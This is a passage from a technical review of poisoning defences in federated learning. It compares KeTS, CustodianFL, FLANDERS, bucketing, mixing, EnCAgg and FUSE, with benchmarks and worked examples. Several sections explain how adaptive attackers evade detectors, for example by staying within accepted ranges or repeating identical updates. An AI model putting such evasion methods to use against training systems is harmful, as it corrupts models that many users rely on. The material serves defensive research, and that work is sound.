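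Gangwal and colleagues compared *KeTS* with Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and *FLTrust* under six untargeted attacks. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and 80 took part in each of the 50 rounds. On average, *KeTS* beat the best of the other defenses by more than 24% on MNIST and more than 14% on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy under attack stayed above 82% on MNIST and 60% on Fashion-MNIST, close to the 83.8% and 61.3% that plain averaging reached without attackers. *FLTrust* needed more than 2,000 trusted examples to match *KeTS* on MNIST, over three times as many as a client held. These results are direct evidence that a client's history can replace test data at the server, at least against these attacks.

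But 84% is low for MNIST. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, *FLTrust* misclassified only 5% of handwritten digits. The model in the *KeTS* tests was probably still far from fully trained, and at that stage successive updates tend to point in the same direction. Gangwal and colleagues observed similarities near 1 and distances near zero for honest clients. Later in training, when the remaining error is small, random variation between batches affects the updates more and could make them less alike.

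That would be a serious problem for *KeTS*, because its trust scores can fall but never rise. An honest client that loses 0.01 per round has half of its trust left after 50 rounds and none after 100. The distance term also depends on how long the updates are, so a value of $\beta$ that suits one network could reduce every client's trust to zero on another.

Gangwal and colleagues also tested attackers who changed their behaviour during training. *KeTS* caught both clients that started sending poisoned updates partway through and attackers that stopped, because their updates suddenly changed direction. An honest client could also be permanently excluded if its data changed abruptly, for example because a phone got a new owner who writes in another language.

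*KeTS* also has trouble detecting attackers whose updates are consistent across rounds. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping appears benign under *KeTS*, since a client with mislabelled data keeps pushing the model in the same direction. They suggest combining *KeTS* with the median or the trimmed mean, but those rules suppress honest clients with unusual data, whom *KeTS* was meant to protect. An attacker who knows the formula can avoid losing any trust, even without mislabelled data, by sending exactly the same harmful update every round, which gives a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0.

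### A first check that decides whether to run a second

Most of the methods so far check every round for an attack, and some remove clients whether or not there is one. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use earlier rounds to decide whether to look more closely. They built their system, CustodianFL, for deployments where attacks are rare.

In the first stage, the server computes the cosine similarity between each client's new model and two references: the last shared model and the client's own last accepted model. If every similarity is at least $\gamma$, the server averages all the models as usual. If any similarity is below $\gamma$, the second stage begins. The server measures each model's distance from the last shared model, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances, and removes every model whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$.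 With $\gamma = 0.5$, Han and colleagues correctly identified whether an attack was present at least 93% of the time.

In a round without attackers, the first stage helps mainly by preserving honest updates, and less by saving computing time. Han and colleagues refer to the "3σ rule" for outliers but usually set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the distances follow a normal distribution, as they assume, the second stage would remove 31% of the clients in a round without attackers. With ten clients, the server would lose about three honest models in each such round. The first stage prevents this loss unless it raises a false alarm.

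Both stages need only one pass over the models, and the server examines just the second-to-last layer, which has 7,936 of the 1,199,882 parameters in one network. Skipping the second stage saves more time when the server must also produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets clients verify the check without seeing its inputs. The second stage accounts for nearly two thirds of the proving time.

$\lambda$ must be low because attackers raise the standard deviation, and four equally distant attackers among ten clients are only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and four clients in ten sending random weights, the server removed all 400 poisoned models over 100 rounds and no honest ones. Han and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 2 for label flipping, where only one client in ten was malicious. That setting would miss the group of four. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends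 on the number of attackers, which CustodianFL is meant to work without knowing.

The first stage also becomes less useful as the number of clients grows, because one suspicious client is enough to start the second. Suppose each honest client has a 1% chance of falling below $\gamma$ in a given round. In rounds without an attack, the server would then start the second stage about 10% of the time with ten clients and 63% of the time with 100.

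Subtle attacks may never trigger this check. The server compares complete models, and a short update changes a model's direction only slightly. For the similarity with the last shared model to fall below 0.5, the angle between the two must exceed 60 degrees, which requires an update at least 87% as long as the model or, here, as the layer the server examines. Random weights and heavily scaled updates can be that long, but a careful attacker can easily keep updates shorter. The comparison with the client's own last model has the same weakness. Han and colleagues tested backdoors, but they compared defences mainly by accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a good backdoor barely affects.

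Han and colleagues propose a different version of the defence to counter attackers who adapt to it. Every client receives the shared model, so an attacker can use it to craft a poisoned model that resembles the reference. The server therefore discards its stored models and applies Multi-Krum to the current round's models to estimate a new reference. In tests with 10 and 30 clients, 40% of them malicious, this version kept accuracy close to that of training without an attack. But it no longer uses history, so a consistent record can't protect an honest client with unusual data.

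### Why phones have no history to compare

The main tests of FLANDERS, KeTS and CustodianFL used clients that took part in most or all rounds. Hospitals and banks can take part that often, but phones rarely do. Gabrielli and colleagues see a disadvantage for FLANDERS in cross-device training, because the server is unlikely to pick the same client in consecutive rounds.

The 342,477 users of the Stack Overflow dataset can illustrate the size of the problem. If a server picks 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds, it makes 75,000 picks in all, so the average client takes part

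$$\frac{50 \times 1{,}500}{342{,}477} \approx 0.22$$

times. If the choice is random, 80% of the clients never take part, 18% do so once and only 2% return. About 10% of all updates come from a client that has sent one before, usually hundreds of rounds earlier. The shared model will have changed a great deal by then, and a forecast based on its old curvature would be of little use. FLANDERS forecasts from the immediately preceding round, so it needs clients that take part twice in a row. That would happen about 11 times in the entire training run.

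The server could pick from a smaller pool of phones to get updates from each one more often, but the model would then learn from fewer users. Even moderate gaps in participation appear to lower accuracy. In a test of FLANDERS with ten clients, two of them malicious, accuracy on MNIST was 92% when all ten took part in every round, 83% when five did and 75% when two did. Some of this drop may have come from training on fewer clients per round. Gabrielli and colleagues didn't report results without attackers for the same settings, so it's unclear how much.

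When a client has no usable record, FLANDERS and CustodianFL compare its model with the shared model instead. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes FLANDERS similar to Krum in cross-device training. A phone with unusual data has the same disadvantage as in a single-round comparison, because its honest model may lie far from the shared one. An attacker who can register new clients could also exploit this by using each one only once, so that the server never has a history to check.

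Keeping records also weakens privacy. To recognise a returning phone, the server needs a lasting identifier for it, which cross-device systems normally avoid. It also has to keep individual models or updates that it could otherwise delete after averaging. For the 1,663,370-parameter network, storing one update for each of the 342,477 users would take about 2.3 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Keeping only 500 parameters of each update would reduce this to about 0.7 gigabytes and expose less, but it would still link a person's contributions over time. Gabrielli and colleagues warn that a curious server could study the models it keeps for forecasting and infer details about each client's data. A series of updates from the same phone could also reveal changes in its user's life that a single update wouldn't show, such as a new language or illness.

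## Honest clients with unusual data

Phones rarely have a usable history of past updates, so the server mostly has to judge each update by comparing it with the others in the same round. This fails when an honest client has rare data, because its update can be further from the rest than a poisoned one.

### A rare client and a cautious attacker

Suppose ten clients update one parameter. Eight ordinary clients send 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.1. The ninth is honest but has rare data, and sends 0.2. The tenth is an attacker who wants to lower the parameter without attracting attention, and sends 0.85.

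The median of the ten values is 0.975, and the median absolute deviation is 0.075. The client with rare data is about 10.3 of these deviations from the median (0.775/0.075), and the attacker is about 1.7 away. A server with a cutoff of 3.5 removes the honest client and keeps the attacker.

In this case the filter does more harm than the attack. The nine honest clients average 0.911. Without the filter, the average of all ten clients is 0.905, an error of 0.006. With the filter, the average is 0.983, an error of 0.072, about twelve times as large. A cutoff above 10.3 would keep the honest client's update of 0.2, but the attacker could then also send 0.2 without being filtered out.

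Honest updates can look unusual for two reasons, which *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. The first is that a client has few examples, which makes its update noisy even if its data are ordinary. The second is that its data differ from other clients' data, which makes its update different however many examples it has. Both often apply to the same user. In FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, writers differ in style and in how many characters they contributed. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the differences caused by the data.

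### When no update is typical

A single rare client is the simplest case. When no client is typical, robust rules can fail even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which a slight majority of clients send −1 and the rest send +1. If six of eleven clients send −1, the average is about −0.09, but the median is −1. Krum also returns −1 or +1, because it always picks one client's update.

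They found the same effect with handwritten digits. They made each digit rarer than the one before and divided the data among 20 clients by digit. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4% because it learned only the two or three most common digits.

An attacker can exploit differences among honest clients' data without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, all malicious clients copy one honest client's update, so that client's data counts several times over and everyone else's counts for less. Because the copies are identical to the original, no filter can distinguish them by content.

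### How much error is unavoidable

Theorists measure how much honest clients differ by their gradients. Let $L_i$ be the loss of client $i$, $H$ the set of honest clients and $L_H$ their average loss. The usual condition is that, for every model $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \leq G^2 .$$

$G$ is zero if all honest clients have the same gradients, and it grows as their data diverge.

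A small example shows why some error is unavoidable. Suppose each client's loss is $(w-a)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = a$. Nine clients appear to have $a = 0$ and one appears to have $a = 10$, and the server has been told that one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious client is the one at 10, the best model for the honest clients is $w = 0$. If it is one of the nine, the honest clients are eight at 0 and one at 10, and the best model is $w = 10/9$, or about 1.11. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must return the same model. The midpoint minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still off by about 0.56 in either case.

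The error doubles if the unusual client prefers 20 instead of 10. It also grows with the number of attackers. If two of the ten clients report 10 and any two of the ten may be malicious, the best model could be 0 or 2.5, so the smallest error the server can guarantee is 1.25.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, then for any training algorithm there are cases in which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient stays at or above a constant times $\delta G^2$, no matter how many rounds training runs. That gradient would be zero at the best model.

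The condition with $G$ alone is too strict for even simple tasks. Suppose one client's loss is $w^2/2$ and another's doesn't depend on $w$. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, and the difference has no limit as $w$ grows, so no fixed $G$ works. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the difference grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \leq G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 .$$

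The two clients satisfy this with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

When $B = 0$, this is the familiar honest majority. When $B = 1$, the malicious share has to stay below a third, and when $B = 2$, below a sixth. Below that limit, the honest clients' loss can still exceed its minimum by at least

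$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta} ,$$

where $\delta = f/n$ is the malicious share and $\mu$ the least curvature of the loss. With 100 clients and $B = 1$, the second fraction is 0.14 for 10 attackers, 0.5 for 20 and 3 for 30. Three times as many attackers therefore raise the minimum error 21-fold.

These are worst cases, and Karimireddy and colleagues also found an exception for models with so many parameters that one model can suit every honest client. At that model all honest gradients are zero, so $G$ can be zero too. As training approaches it, honest updates become more alike and attacks stand out more. They proved that training can then reach the best model despite attackers, as long as $B$ and the share of malicious clients are small enough. They consider having this many parameters realistic for modern neural networks, though a model small enough to train on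 a phone may not have enough.

### What the limit means for client-side validation

Having clients test the models doesn't remove the limit that the theorem places on statistics over updates. The theorem covers any algorithm with access to the clients' loss functions, including one that asks clients how well a model does on their data. A malicious client can invent a dataset and answer every question as an honest client with those data would. If only one hospital has cases of some disease, nobody else can confirm that its update helps the model recognise that disease.

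Validation can still help without contradicting the theorem, because in practice a rare kind of data is often spread thinly over several clients. If three other phones hold some text in the same rare language, their tests can show that the update at 0.2 lowers their error and the one at 0.85 doesn't. The distances between the ten updates don't reveal this. A server with trusted examples of the language could run the same tests.

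### Averaging updates before comparing them

Several remedies make honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server

1. shuffles the updates at random,
2. divides them into buckets of $s$ updates and averages each bucket, and
3. applies the median, Krum or another rule to the averages.

Zhao and colleagues also average updates in random groups, but they send the averages to clients for testing. In the example with eleven clients at −1 and +1, a server that averaged updates in random pairs, with one client left over, would get a median of 0 in 87% of draws and −0.5 in the other 13%. Both are much closer to the true average of −0.09 than the median of −1 it would get without grouping.

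The table shows the effect on handwritten digits. The first two columns of results come from the test with rare classes and no attackers. The last two come from a test with equally common classes, in which 5 of 25 clients carried out a mimic attack. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and, if a client's update differs from that guess by more than $\tau$, shortens the difference to length $\tau$.

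| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Pairs improved every robust rule that had failed, but under the mimic attack none of the rules beat the plain average.

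Bucketing can also increase the malicious share, because one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. Buckets of $s$ updates can multiply that share by $s$. With three attackers among ten clients, buckets of two can leave three of five buckets poisoned, which is a majority. Small groups of organisations can hardly use the method. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that bucketing is impossible with four hospitals and that six hospitals with one possible attacker leave just three buckets.

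Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object to the shuffle itself, because an unlucky draw can ruin a round. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. If the server expects up to $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j},$$

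where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. It then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. With eleven clients at −1 and +1 and $f = 1$, each client at −1 becomes −0.2 and each client at +1 becomes 0, so the median is −0.2. With $f = 4$, the mixing covers only seven updates and the median is −0.71. The more attackers the server prepares for, the less the method helps minorities.

The test of both methods used handwritten digits and 17 clients with very heterogeneous data (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.1$), four of them malicious. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy.

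| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing was clearly the best, but its best result was still 19 points below training without attackers. These figures are also the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, and a server without test data would have no way to determine when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that the digits in this dataset are so easy to tell apart that results on it can overstate how well a method works on harder pictures.

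Neither method helps when only one client has unusual data. In the first example, pairing the client at 0.2 with another lowers just one of five buckets, and the median excludes that bucket. With mixing and $f = 1$, the update at 0.2 becomes 0.883 and the other nine all become 0.983. The median is then 0.983, the same result the server got when it discarded the honest client's update.

That result is consistent with the theory that mixing is optimal, because a rule can be optimal for honest clients on average and still ignore one of them completely. Allouah and colleagues rate a rule by the smallest $\kappa$ for which its squared error never exceeds $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/8 for one attacker among ten clients. The honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.258, so even the best possible rule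 could only guarantee an error of no more than $0.258\sqrt{1/8}$, or 0.091. Excluding the client with rare data causes an error of 0.072, which is within that limit.

The guarantee for mixing is also weaker than it seems in small groups. Mixing multiplies $\kappa + 1$ by at most $8f/(n-f)$, which is below 1 only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. Mixing did better than this formula guarantees in the tests with four attackers among 17 clients.

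### Allowing several honest groups

Unusual clients sometimes form groups. A keyboard app may have users in five languages, and a server that splits updates into two clusters and discards the smaller one would lose whole languages. The server can instead let the number of clusters vary. In the version of *FLShield* that groups similar updates, Kabir and colleagues run k-means with different numbers of clusters and keep the number with the best silhouette score. The score is high when updates lie close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster.

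Clustering doesn't reveal which groups are honest, though. Four attackers who send similar updates form as tight a cluster as four honest speakers of a rare language. In *FLShield*, validating clients decide which groups to trust by testing the average of each group's updates.

Kabir and colleagues also measured the distances between updates when 40% of clients relabelled coats as shirts in Fashion-MNIST. They tested an even data split, a split in which half of each client's examples came from a single class, and a Dirichlet split. In all three, two honest updates were closer on average than an honest and a malicious one. This supports server-side statistics only weakly, because a detector has to judge single updates, and the averages can differ even when many of the individual distances overlap. In the second split, each class dominated the data of about ten clients, so no client was a lone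 outlier. Kabir and colleagues warn that uneven data can make honest updates diverge more than malicious ones.

A server that doesn't use validators needs some other reference to recognise the honest groups. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, use a few clients that the operator already knows to be honest. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It reduces every update to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most.
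2. It computes the distances between the known honest clients and takes one of the smaller ones as a radius $\varepsilon$. With four such clients there are six distances, and it takes the second smallest.
3. It runs DBSCAN, a method that links points within $\varepsilon$ of one another where they are dense enough and marks isolated points as noise. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
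4. It picks the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest one if they are isolated, and drops members more than $3\varepsilon$ from every known honest client. It keeps the noise points for now.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points at the edge of this cluster. They are meant to act as bridges to honest updates that lie just outside it.
6. The server clusters again, discards whatever is still outside and averages the original updates of the clients that remain.

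The radius adapts to each round, growing early in training, when honest updates differ widely, and shrinking later. The method also doesn't need an honest majority. With 60% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging without an attack. *FLTrust* withstood one of the attacks but fell to about 20% under the other two, and five other defences fell below 20% under all three. In a separate test, the attacker knew the method and hid the poison in directions that the two numbers don't capture. Accuracy fell to 94.7%, while the next best defence reached 76.1%.

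The results provide much less evidence about unusual clients. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they divided the pictures among clients or report how many honest updates the server rejected. The bridges, which are meant to help honest outliers, improved results on news recommendation by only about 0.1 points. The gain may be small because, as in the first example, a bridge from the ordinary clients to the one at 0.2 would have to pass the attacker at 0.85.

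*EnCAgg* also replaces trusted data with trusted clients, which may be no easier to find. The method allows up to half of all honest clients to be known. A group of hospitals could vet some of its members, but an operator can't vouch for phones. If all the known clients have ordinary data, the radius reflects only how much ordinary clients differ from one another.

The same trade-off applies to any adaptive threshold. In the first example, the cutoff of 3.5 deviations accepts values down to 0.71. If the ordinary clients differed twice as much, the cutoff would accept values twice as far from the median, and an attacker could use that wider range just as an honest client could.

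In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to describe what an honest update can look like instead of how far it may stray. They work with training that deliberately favours clients the model serves badly. Each client multiplies its update by its own loss, so the server can't tell from length alone whether an update four times the usual length comes from an honest client with a high loss or from an attacker who scaled it up.

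In one defence, the server holds 20 labelled examples of each class and computes the update that each class alone would produce. An honest client's update should be roughly a weighted sum of these, with no negative coefficients. The update from a client that holds only one rare class fits well, even if no other client resembles it, while an update with its sign reversed doesn't. The server first rejects updates whose coefficients add up to far more than the median total, then rejects those that fit worst until it has rejected a fixed number.

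With ten honest and four malicious clients per round, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for *FLTrust*. For the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy, it was 63.6%, compared with 30.5% for *FLTrust*. Across four datasets, the server rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest updates from clients with a high loss.

This is the best evidence here that a server can protect clients with unusual data, but it applies to only one kind. The method assumes that each class looks the same on every device, so the server accepts updates from a client with an unusual mix of digits but may reject those from a client with unusual handwriting. The server also needs examples of the rare class. None of the seven attacks was a backdoor or used false labels. Because the server always rejects four of the ten updates, it would discard four honest ones in a round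 without attackers.

### Who bears the false positives

An overall false positive rate of 5% could mean that every client loses one update in twenty, or that the server rejects the same 5% of clients in every round. Unusual data make the second more likely, because the same clients tend to be unusual each time. In Karimireddy and colleagues' test with rare digits, the entire loss of accuracy was in the rare classes.

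Large clients can lose influence as well as small ones. Malkani did 54,214 training runs, each with four to six participants, on medical data that real institutions or regions had collected. Median-type rules and centred clipping gave the least influence to whichever participant sent the most atypical updates. For heart disease, that was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 6% of the training data. For breast cancer and pictures of skin lesions, larger participants tended to lose influence. All the models were linear, so the pattern may differ in deep networks.

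Excluding a large hospital also hurts everyone else. Leaving out the largest one lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points on the heart data and by 7.5 to 10.4 points on the skin pictures. When that hospital attacked, rules that treat all hospitals equally lost at most another 3.8 points, so a false alarm about it would lower accuracy far more than the attack itself did under those rules. Weighting hospitals by their amount of data protects large ones from exclusion but lets them do more damage if they attack. One hospital held 53.4% of the skin pictures, so it alone determined the weighted median, and when it attacked, rules that depended on the weights lost another 16.1 to 25.1 points.

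Lowering a suspected client's weight seems fairer than excluding the client. The next table shows the results of four policies on the ten clients from the first example. The honest clients' average is 0.911. The last column shows what happens if the attacker sends −9 instead of 0.85.

| Policy for values beyond the cutoff | Attacker sends 0.85 | Attacker sends −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0.905 | −0.08 |
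| Reject them | 0.983 | 1.00 |
| Halve their weight | 0.942 | 0.40 |
| Move them to the cutoff | 0.956 | 0.943 |

Halving the weight helps the honest client but leaves the server exposed to extreme values. Clipping, which moves values to the cutoff, gives a result closer to the honest average than rejection does in both cases. The client with rare data keeps about a third of its influence on the parameter in every round, so the model can still learn from it slowly.

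A generous clipping limit is fairer to unusual clients but also lets attackers influence the model more. Karimireddy and colleagues set a generous limit, and accuracy with rare digits matched that of plain averaging, probably because few updates were clipped. Malkani started from the median distance of honest updates, which shortens about half of them, and atypical hospitals lost influence.

A model can perform poorly for a minority even if the operator never rejects an honest client. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make the model treat groups of people unequally while keeping overall accuracy almost unchanged and updates within the normal range. Distances between updates don't measure this inequality, so *Fairis* weights clients by an explicit fairness score.

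## What independent tests show

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own defences, using data and attacks they chose. The defences often do worse in other people's tests, especially when clients differ from one another.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues used their benchmark FLPoison to run 15 attacks against 17 server-side defences. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and divided each dataset among the clients both evenly and unevenly (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$). Clients either sent an update after every training step or trained for longer between uploads, as phones do to save communication. This makes 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round, as in cross-silo training.

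The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight untargeted attacks and both ways of training. Without an attack, the average across all defences was 95% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. DnC finds the direction in which the round's updates vary most and drops the updates furthest out in that direction.

| Defence | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
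|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| Krum | 71 | 46 | 70 | 51 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 44 | 63 | 60 |
| Median | 89 | 56 | 72 | 66 |
| FLAME | 90 | 63 | 75 | 60 |
| DnC | 96 | 70 | 76 | 64 |
| FLTrust | 94 | 90 | 74 | 70 |

All the defences in the table lost accuracy when the data were uneven. With uneven data, Krum did worse than the plain average on both datasets, and the trimmed mean did worse on MNIST. *FLTrust* lost the least accuracy, but it needs trusted examples at the server. In the benchmark, these came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case. DnC did best among the defences that use only the clients' updates, but its accuracy on uneven MNIST was still about 25 points below normal.

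Crude attacks were surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the defences was 50% when attackers sent random noise and 54% when they flipped the signs of their updates, compared with 66% to 70% under three attacks that keep poisoned updates close to honest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attack can lose much of its effect if it has to meet too many conditions to avoid detection.

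The other seven attacks were targeted, and most of them planted backdoors. The next table shows how often, in per cent, these attacks made the model give the answer the attacker wanted, so lower numbers are better.

| Defence | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84 | 69 | 57 | 59 |
| Krum | 16 | 42 | 8 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 79 | 60 | 67 | 57 |
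| Median | 40 | 45 | 52 | 57 |
| FLAME | 9 | 35 | 17 | 19 |
| DnC | 49 | 58 | 13 | 22 |
| FLTrust | 21 | 17 | 47 | 46 |

The ranking is very different. Krum was one of the best defences here, while attacks against *FLTrust* succeeded almost half the time on CIFAR-10. *FLAME* was the only method near the top in both tables when the data were even. However, with uneven CIFAR-10 data and an upload after every step, the model protected by Krum reached only 45% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 55% for plain averaging.

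These averages overstate how well the defences work because they include attacks that hardly worked against any defence, when an attacker would choose a more effective one. On CIFAR-10, one of the seven attacks succeeded only 5% of the time across all defences, while the simplest backdoor, a fixed mark on the training pictures, succeeded 74% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers among 50 clients on MNIST. As attackers increased from 5 to 24, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with DnC and FLTrust. Krum's guarantee holds for at most 23 attackers among 50 clients, so it did not cover the test with 24.

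The benchmark probably underrates some methods. Bucketing, which first averages updates in small groups, reached 45% accuracy on evenly divided digits under the targeted attacks, while plain averaging reached 95%. Karimireddy and colleagues had reached 93% by averaging updates in pairs and then applying Krum, on harder, uneven data but without an attack. Such a large difference suggests that the benchmark used unsuitable settings. FoolsGold didn't run on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of reason. Operators who install these defences could have similar problems.

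### What the original experiments left out

Khan and colleagues' review of 50 defence papers helps explain why published results look better. Half of the papers used evenly distributed data, and around 30% relied on MNIST alone. About 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping. Only 24% considered cross-device training, and 4% reported results for individual clients. More recent work has not settled on a common standard either. Raj P V and colleagues complain that datasets, attack settings and measures of success vary too much to compare methods easily.

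Khan and colleagues re-tested several defences to find out how much these choices matter. In most tests, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the attackers knew both the server's rule and the honest clients' updates. This is a worst case, since real attackers would rarely see other clients' updates.

On MNIST, an attack tailored to the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most about two points. On CIFAR-10, the same attack lowered it by up to 50 points. The attack also did much more damage when data was spread less evenly across clients. On Fashion-MNIST with moderately uneven data (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$), it lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%. With very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$), it lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51%.

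The attack also did less damage when clients trained for longer between uploads. When clients uploaded after every step, training on MNIST took 2,000 rounds, and the attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With longer training between uploads, 50 rounds were enough, which gave attackers less time, and accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. About 40% of the surveyed papers had clients upload after every step, so in this respect their results overstate the threat from untargeted attacks.

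Overall accuracy can hide much of the damage. On a version of CIFAR-10 where one class had ten times as many training pictures as each of the others, the model under attack scored 48% overall, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 27%. The common class raised the overall figure. On FEMNIST, the attack reduced overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update, did no better. Khan and colleagues first tested it against attackers who slightly corrupted their training data. FLDetector caught all of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where the data come from real writers and honest updates differ more from one another. Khan and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the method and kept their updates close to its predictions. The table gives the results with 20% malicious clients.

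| Dataset | Upload after each step: honest clients removed | Upload after each step: malicious clients missed | Longer training: honest clients removed | Longer training: malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A detector that fails like this can increase the proportion of malicious clients. In the first row, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. With uploads after each step, the server removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the attackers, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%. Smaller groups of attackers were not much easier to find. The server caught every malicious client in only two of the 32 combinations of dataset, training method and attacker share (5% to 20%).

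### Attackers who know the test

A detector is only useful if it accepts most honest updates, so the range it accepts has to be about as wide as the spread of those updates. An attacker who knows which statistic the detector uses can choose a harmful update within that range. Better tuning doesn't solve this, because any limit strict enough to exclude that update would also exclude honest clients who send similar values.

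The same range limits the damage. Suppose the server accepts all the honest updates and nothing further than $r$ from their average. If a share $p$ of the accepted updates is malicious, the attackers can move the combined average by at most

$$p\,r .$$

If 20 of 100 clients are attackers and the server's limit is three standard deviations, the attackers can move a parameter by up to 0.6 standard deviations per round. Without a limit, they could move it any distance. If honest clients' updates vary half as much and the server tightens its limit to match, the attackers can move the parameter only half as far.

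The attackers' shift of 0.6 standard deviations is still large, because the average of 80 honest updates varies by chance by only about $1/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.11, of a standard deviation. The shift is more than five times that, even though none of the attackers' updates looks unusual. They can also push in the same direction every round, while the noise tends to cancel out.

Honest updates differ more from one another when clients hold different kinds of data, which can make poisoned updates harder to detect. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes two attacks that keep poisoned updates no further from honest ones than honest updates are from one another. On evenly divided digits, with an upload after every step, average accuracy across the defences was 87% and 88% under these attacks. On unevenly divided digits, it was 28% and 26%. But on CIFAR-10, when clients trained for longer between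 uploads, accuracy under the same attacks was between 71% and 74%, close to the level without an attack.

The limit also applies only to what the server measures. For example, checking an update's direction doesn't restrict its length, and checking its distance doesn't restrict how a small change affects the model's answers. Combining several measures restricts attackers more. Validation on clients' devices also accepts a range of results, but attackers can only estimate that range.

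### How many devices an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) put the realistic maximum share of compromised phones at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only tamper with training data, and 0.01% for attackers who control the update itself, which requires breaking into the device. They argue that the 20% to 50% typically assumed in earlier research on untargeted attacks does not reflect real deployments. In a keyboard app with a billion installations, 20% would be 200 million phones.

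For the keyboard app, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker would then have to unlock the phones, evade Android's tampering checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly, such as by stealing passwords. An attacker who used phones that come with malware already installed would avoid buying them but would still have to pay the engineers. The two percentages are estimates based on surveys and conversations with experts in federated learning, not on a count of actual attacks.

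The share of phones that are malicious matters mostly because the server picks so few phones each round. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious phone. If 20% are malicious, almost every round includes at least one.

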